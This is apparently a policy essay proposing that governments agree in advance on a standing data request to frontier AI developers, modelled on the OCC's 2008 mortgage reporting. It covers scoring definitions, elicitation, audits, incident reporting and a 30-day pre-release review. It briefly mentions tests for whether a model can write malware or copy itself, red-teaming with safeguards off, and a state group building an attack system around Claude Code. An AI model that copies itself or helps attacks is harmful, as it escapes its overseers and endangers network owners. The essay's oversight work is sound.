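If all six claims are true, governments should agree on a standing request with AI developers before an emergency. The first three hold up well. The fourth is false for AI as it stands, and the objections to the last two affect what the request should contain.

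### Few companies and little time

Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so a request to the leading companies would involve even fewer firms than the OCC's. But CAISI, unlike the OCC, depends on the companies' consent.

A short list of companies can also miss important models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its V3.2 model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to work through its answers. The OCC's first report similarly left out some of the most troubled lenders. Officials can partly fill the gap in AI by downloading and testing such models.

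The third premise may be even more important for AI than it was for mortgages. The OCC's first report came 103 days after its order. At the recent pace of one frontier release every 49 days, a leading AI developer would release two more models in that time. But a developer knows roughly when it will release a model, while nobody knew in advance when the housing crash or the pandemic would come. Officials can therefore have the data before a release if they have already agreed on what to ask for.

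### Three true scores for one model

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) shows how much definitions matter. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The researchers had 18 models answer every question six times and calculated several scores from the answers.

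| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 percent | 100 percent | 92.4 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 percent | 100 percent | 85.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 percent | 100 percent | 73.7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 percent | 99.3 percent | 63.0 percent |

The 16 tries consist of four tries at each of the four variants. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right.

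Anthropic could truthfully report that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99, 91 or 63 percent. The lowest figure would rise to 67 percent if refusals counted as correct answers. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 35 percent of the groups when it reasoned little, and for 68 percent at its highest setting.

Google researchers wrote the test and a Google model graded it, so rivals might suspect bias. But when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong, it judged that only about 3 percent might be acceptable.

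The right definition of success depends on the decision. A hospital that wants a model to process routine forms needs the strictest score, because it cannot check every form. An official worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether the model ever succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model breaks into a test network on 5 percent of tries, and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 50 tries has about a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92).

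Officials who collect the result of each try don't have to choose one score for every purpose. These results are the equivalent of loan-level data, and the file would be small. Kelly and colleagues' test produced 3,264 results per model, from which an agency could calculate every figure in the table, or a new one that nobody had thought of when the test began.

Common rules for AI testing are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge." In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published *Best Practice*. It advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring, score every model by the same rules and record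 each change they make to the test.

But the guidance mainly covers tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, long tasks in which a model uses software tools, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. Officials worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons need all three, so someone still has to write the part of the data dictionary that covers them.

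### A capability is not a loan balance

A servicer can look up whether a borrower paid in March, but finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack requires someone to test it. A failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough.

The developer may not know either, because people can get more out of a model without changing it. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to do this: giving the model more computing power for each task, building better software around it, or combining it with something its developer lacks, such as classified data. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers try to anticipate such uses before release but cannot predict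 them all.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in spreading responsibility beyond developers. Even so, the examples are persuasive, and they show that a request asking only what a model can do would not be enough.

The OCC dealt with a milder version of this problem by making servicers improve their records of loan modifications. A request to AI developers can likewise require them to produce information by running specified tests and reporting how they ran them. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. For example, an agency could ask how often two skilled programmers with $10,000 of computing power and two weeks could use the model to break into a standard test network. Another team could then repeat the test, but it would have nothing to repeat if the developer said only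 that the model was "low risk."

Developers would still miss some abilities. The request should therefore let them answer "not tested," so that officials know which abilities developers had not looked for. It should also require an update if developers learn something new after release.

### What government testers can and cannot find

A government with access to a model can run its own tests, so it may not need the developer's figures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that British and US government testers have already found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Government testers may also have classified data that a developer could not use.

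A tester learns only about the models it receives. A company may also have research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a company by its best-behaved model "portfolio blindness." Testing also doesn't reveal training plans or internal use.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They would have private auditors do most of the work, while governments set standards and oversee the auditors. Several of the authors work for testing organizations that might win this business, though the staffing problem is real.

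Government tests and developers' records are more useful together. If officials have a developer's results on the first day, they can repeat some of them as a check and spend the rest of their time on what the developer did not test.

### Secrets, lawsuits and the incentive not to look

Developers have reasons to resist reporting. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation and the risk of lawsuits. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

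Whether a reporting rule discourages testing depends on its wording. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report to it every quarter, including the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" (Federal Register, 2024). In red-team testing, people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. A company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report, so the rule could have given developers a reason not to test.

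A fixed list of required tests largely removes that incentive. If a developer leaves one out, officials can run that test first. Brundage and colleagues go further and say auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, which they say is the practice in other kinds of auditing. Developers could still run a required test halfheartedly, so officials also need to repeat some of the tests.

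Kolt and colleagues propose legally protecting companies that report and penalizing careless or deliberate misreporting. The protection should be narrow. A developer should not be sued merely because it told the government about an accident, but the people hurt in the accident should still be able to sue. Otherwise a company could escape liability for any harm by reporting it.

Kolt and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by sending different information to different recipients. A rival might learn that a model had helped someone attack a network, but not how the developer had trained the model. They also suggest removing the developer's name from reports that other companies see, though they concede that readers might guess it. Readers would often guess correctly, because there are only five or six leading developers.

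A leak from the government could do more harm than a leak to a competitor, and HHS launched its hospital database without a security plan. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors. The agency can also avoid collecting some dangerous details. To judge a biology test, it needs to know whether each try succeeded, but it usually does not need its own copy of the model's instructions.

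### A model request on the OCC's pattern

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers is a useful starting point. The reports would have covered recent work and plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations and explains that the department would have followed up each notice with questions. The department had already sent developers a mandatory survey that January under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to require information from industry.

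The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024 (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the requirement behind it on January 20, 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months*, 2026).

The table shows a possible new request beside the OCC's. CAISI could add it to its voluntary agreements now, and Congress could later require it by law.

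| Question | The OCC in 2008 | Request to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Nine banks with over 90 percent of national banks' servicing | Any that built a model in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time |
| Which models? | Every first mortgage they serviced | Every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those that only staff use |
| Which items? | 64 for each loan | Six groups of items for each model, listed below |
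| Whose definitions? | The OCC's, after comments from the banks and HOPE NOW | CAISI's, after comments from developers and foreign testing bodies |
| What deadline? | 30 days after the end of each month | 10 days after the end of each month; an update on the first day of any review before release; incidents within 72 hours |
| How do officials check? | A vendor's checks and comparison with banks' financial reports | Automatic checks for gaps, repeats of selected tests and a yearly audit |
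| Who else may see it? | The public, as quarterly totals | Different recipients for each group of items |

Brundage and colleagues offer the rule for choosing companies as an illustration. It would need a published method for measuring how far a model is behind the best, but it would exempt small companies without the agency having to name them. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations keeps developers from having to report on every minor experiment.

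One set of definitions would also save developers work. Dugan said in June 2008 that banks had been getting "numerous and differing requests" for mortgage data from Congress, news organizations and state and local governments. AI developers already face different reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union. If those governments accepted the same data dictionary, a developer could prepare one file and send each government the parts it was entitled to.

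The next table lists the items. The choice of recipients mostly follows Kolt and colleagues, who would keep information on development within government and share information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts.

| Group | What the developer sends | Who sees it besides the receiving agency |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and dates | A permanent number for each version; when training ended, when staff started using it and when others will | Other government testers |
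| Training plans | Size, purpose and timing of training planned for the next six months | Only officials who need it |
| Test results | The outcome of each try, with safeguards on and off; the tools, computing power and staff time used; anything not tested | Government testers; developers and experts see totals |
| Internal use | How many staff use the model, for what, and with how much computing power | Only officials who need it |
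| Incidents and near misses | What the model did; when it happened and when the company noticed | Other developers and experts, without trade secrets |
| Safeguards and security | How the company blocks misuse and prevents theft of the model | Other developers and experts, without details that would help an attacker |

Kolt and colleagues give examples of what the tests should cover. Cybersecurity tests should check whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, write malware, trick people into giving up access, and copy itself. Biology tests should check whether a model can explain how to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, and how much it adds to what someone could do without AI.

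Other developers would receive information only if they also reported. This would give companies a reason to take part, and a warning about one model may help a rival fix the same flaw in its own. But a developer confident in its own testing may think it has little to gain. The public would get yearly totals, including how many models the agency reviewed and how many incidents developers reported.

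Officials can check a test without repeating all of it. Suppose a developer reports that a model succeeded in 20 percent of its attempts at a hacking task. If officials repeat the test 100 times under the same conditions, they should usually see between 12 and 28 successes. If they see 40, either the developer made a mistake or the two teams used different tools or settings. The yearly audit should also confirm that the version the developer tested is the one people are using.

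### Fitting the request into 30 days

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners. The OCC's schedule shows how much work must be done beforehand.

| Date in 2008 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | −22 | The OCC meets with the banks, then sends them draft definitions |
| February 29 | 0 | The OCC orders the banks to report |
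| March 31 | 31 | The first data, for October through February, are due |
| April 30 | 61 | The data for March are due |
| June 11 | 103 | The OCC publishes its first report |

The 103 days are more than three times the AI window, but officials can act on data before they publish a report, so the time to the first data is a better comparison. The OCC set the deadline for its first data 31 days after its letter. An agency that sent the same kind of letter on the first day of an AI review would get its first figures a day after the review ended.

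A longer window would help, but not enough. BGR reports that a rejected draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. Even a 90-day window would have ended almost two weeks before the OCC's report.

AI reviews should be faster in some ways, because an agency would be dealing with one company and a few thousand test results instead of nine banks and 23 million loans. But having fewer records would not make it much easier to agree on what counts as a successful cyberattack. The OCC needed three weeks to settle its definitions, even though the banks cooperated and mortgage companies had been measuring late payments for decades.

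Audits take even longer. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lowest relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and takes from a few weeks to a few months. At the second level, auditors interview staff, examine internal records and repeat some of the company's tests, which takes at least months. The two highest levels involve continuous access over years and were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Only a quick audit at the lowest level could be completed within 30 days.

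Auditing every release would also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a lowest-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. For a developer with a new release every 49 days, that would be $2.2 million to $4.5 million a year. Officials would learn more about the company as a whole from a single second-level audit, which might cost $1 million or more. It therefore makes sense to audit security, staff practices and internal use once a year, and to spend the 30 days on what is new about the model.

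Officials and developers should settle these items before any review begins:

- The data dictionary, including what counts as a success, a refusal, a try and an incident
- The list of required tests, with the computing power, tools and staff time for each
- The file format, tried out on a model that is already public
- A secure place to keep the data, and security clearances for the people who will use it
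- Signed terms on trade secrets, onward sharing and legal protection
- The names of the people at the company who will answer questions, and how soon they must reply

The agency can't learn the scores, the release dates or any surprises until the model exists. It also can't prepare questions about unforeseen abilities before then, so it should keep some time free for them.

With the rest in place, the developer could deliver its file with the model on day 1. Officials could look for gaps until day 3, repeat selected tests until day 10 and examine untested abilities until day 22. The developer would then have until day 26 to correct factual errors or fix problems, leaving officials four days to check the fixes and warn the agencies or companies most at risk.

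The executive order allows "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer only 10. The agency should rank its tests in advance and tell developers which ones it will drop if it gets fewer than 30 days. Repeating the developer's own tests should be among the last it drops, because without that check officials would have to take most of the file on trust.
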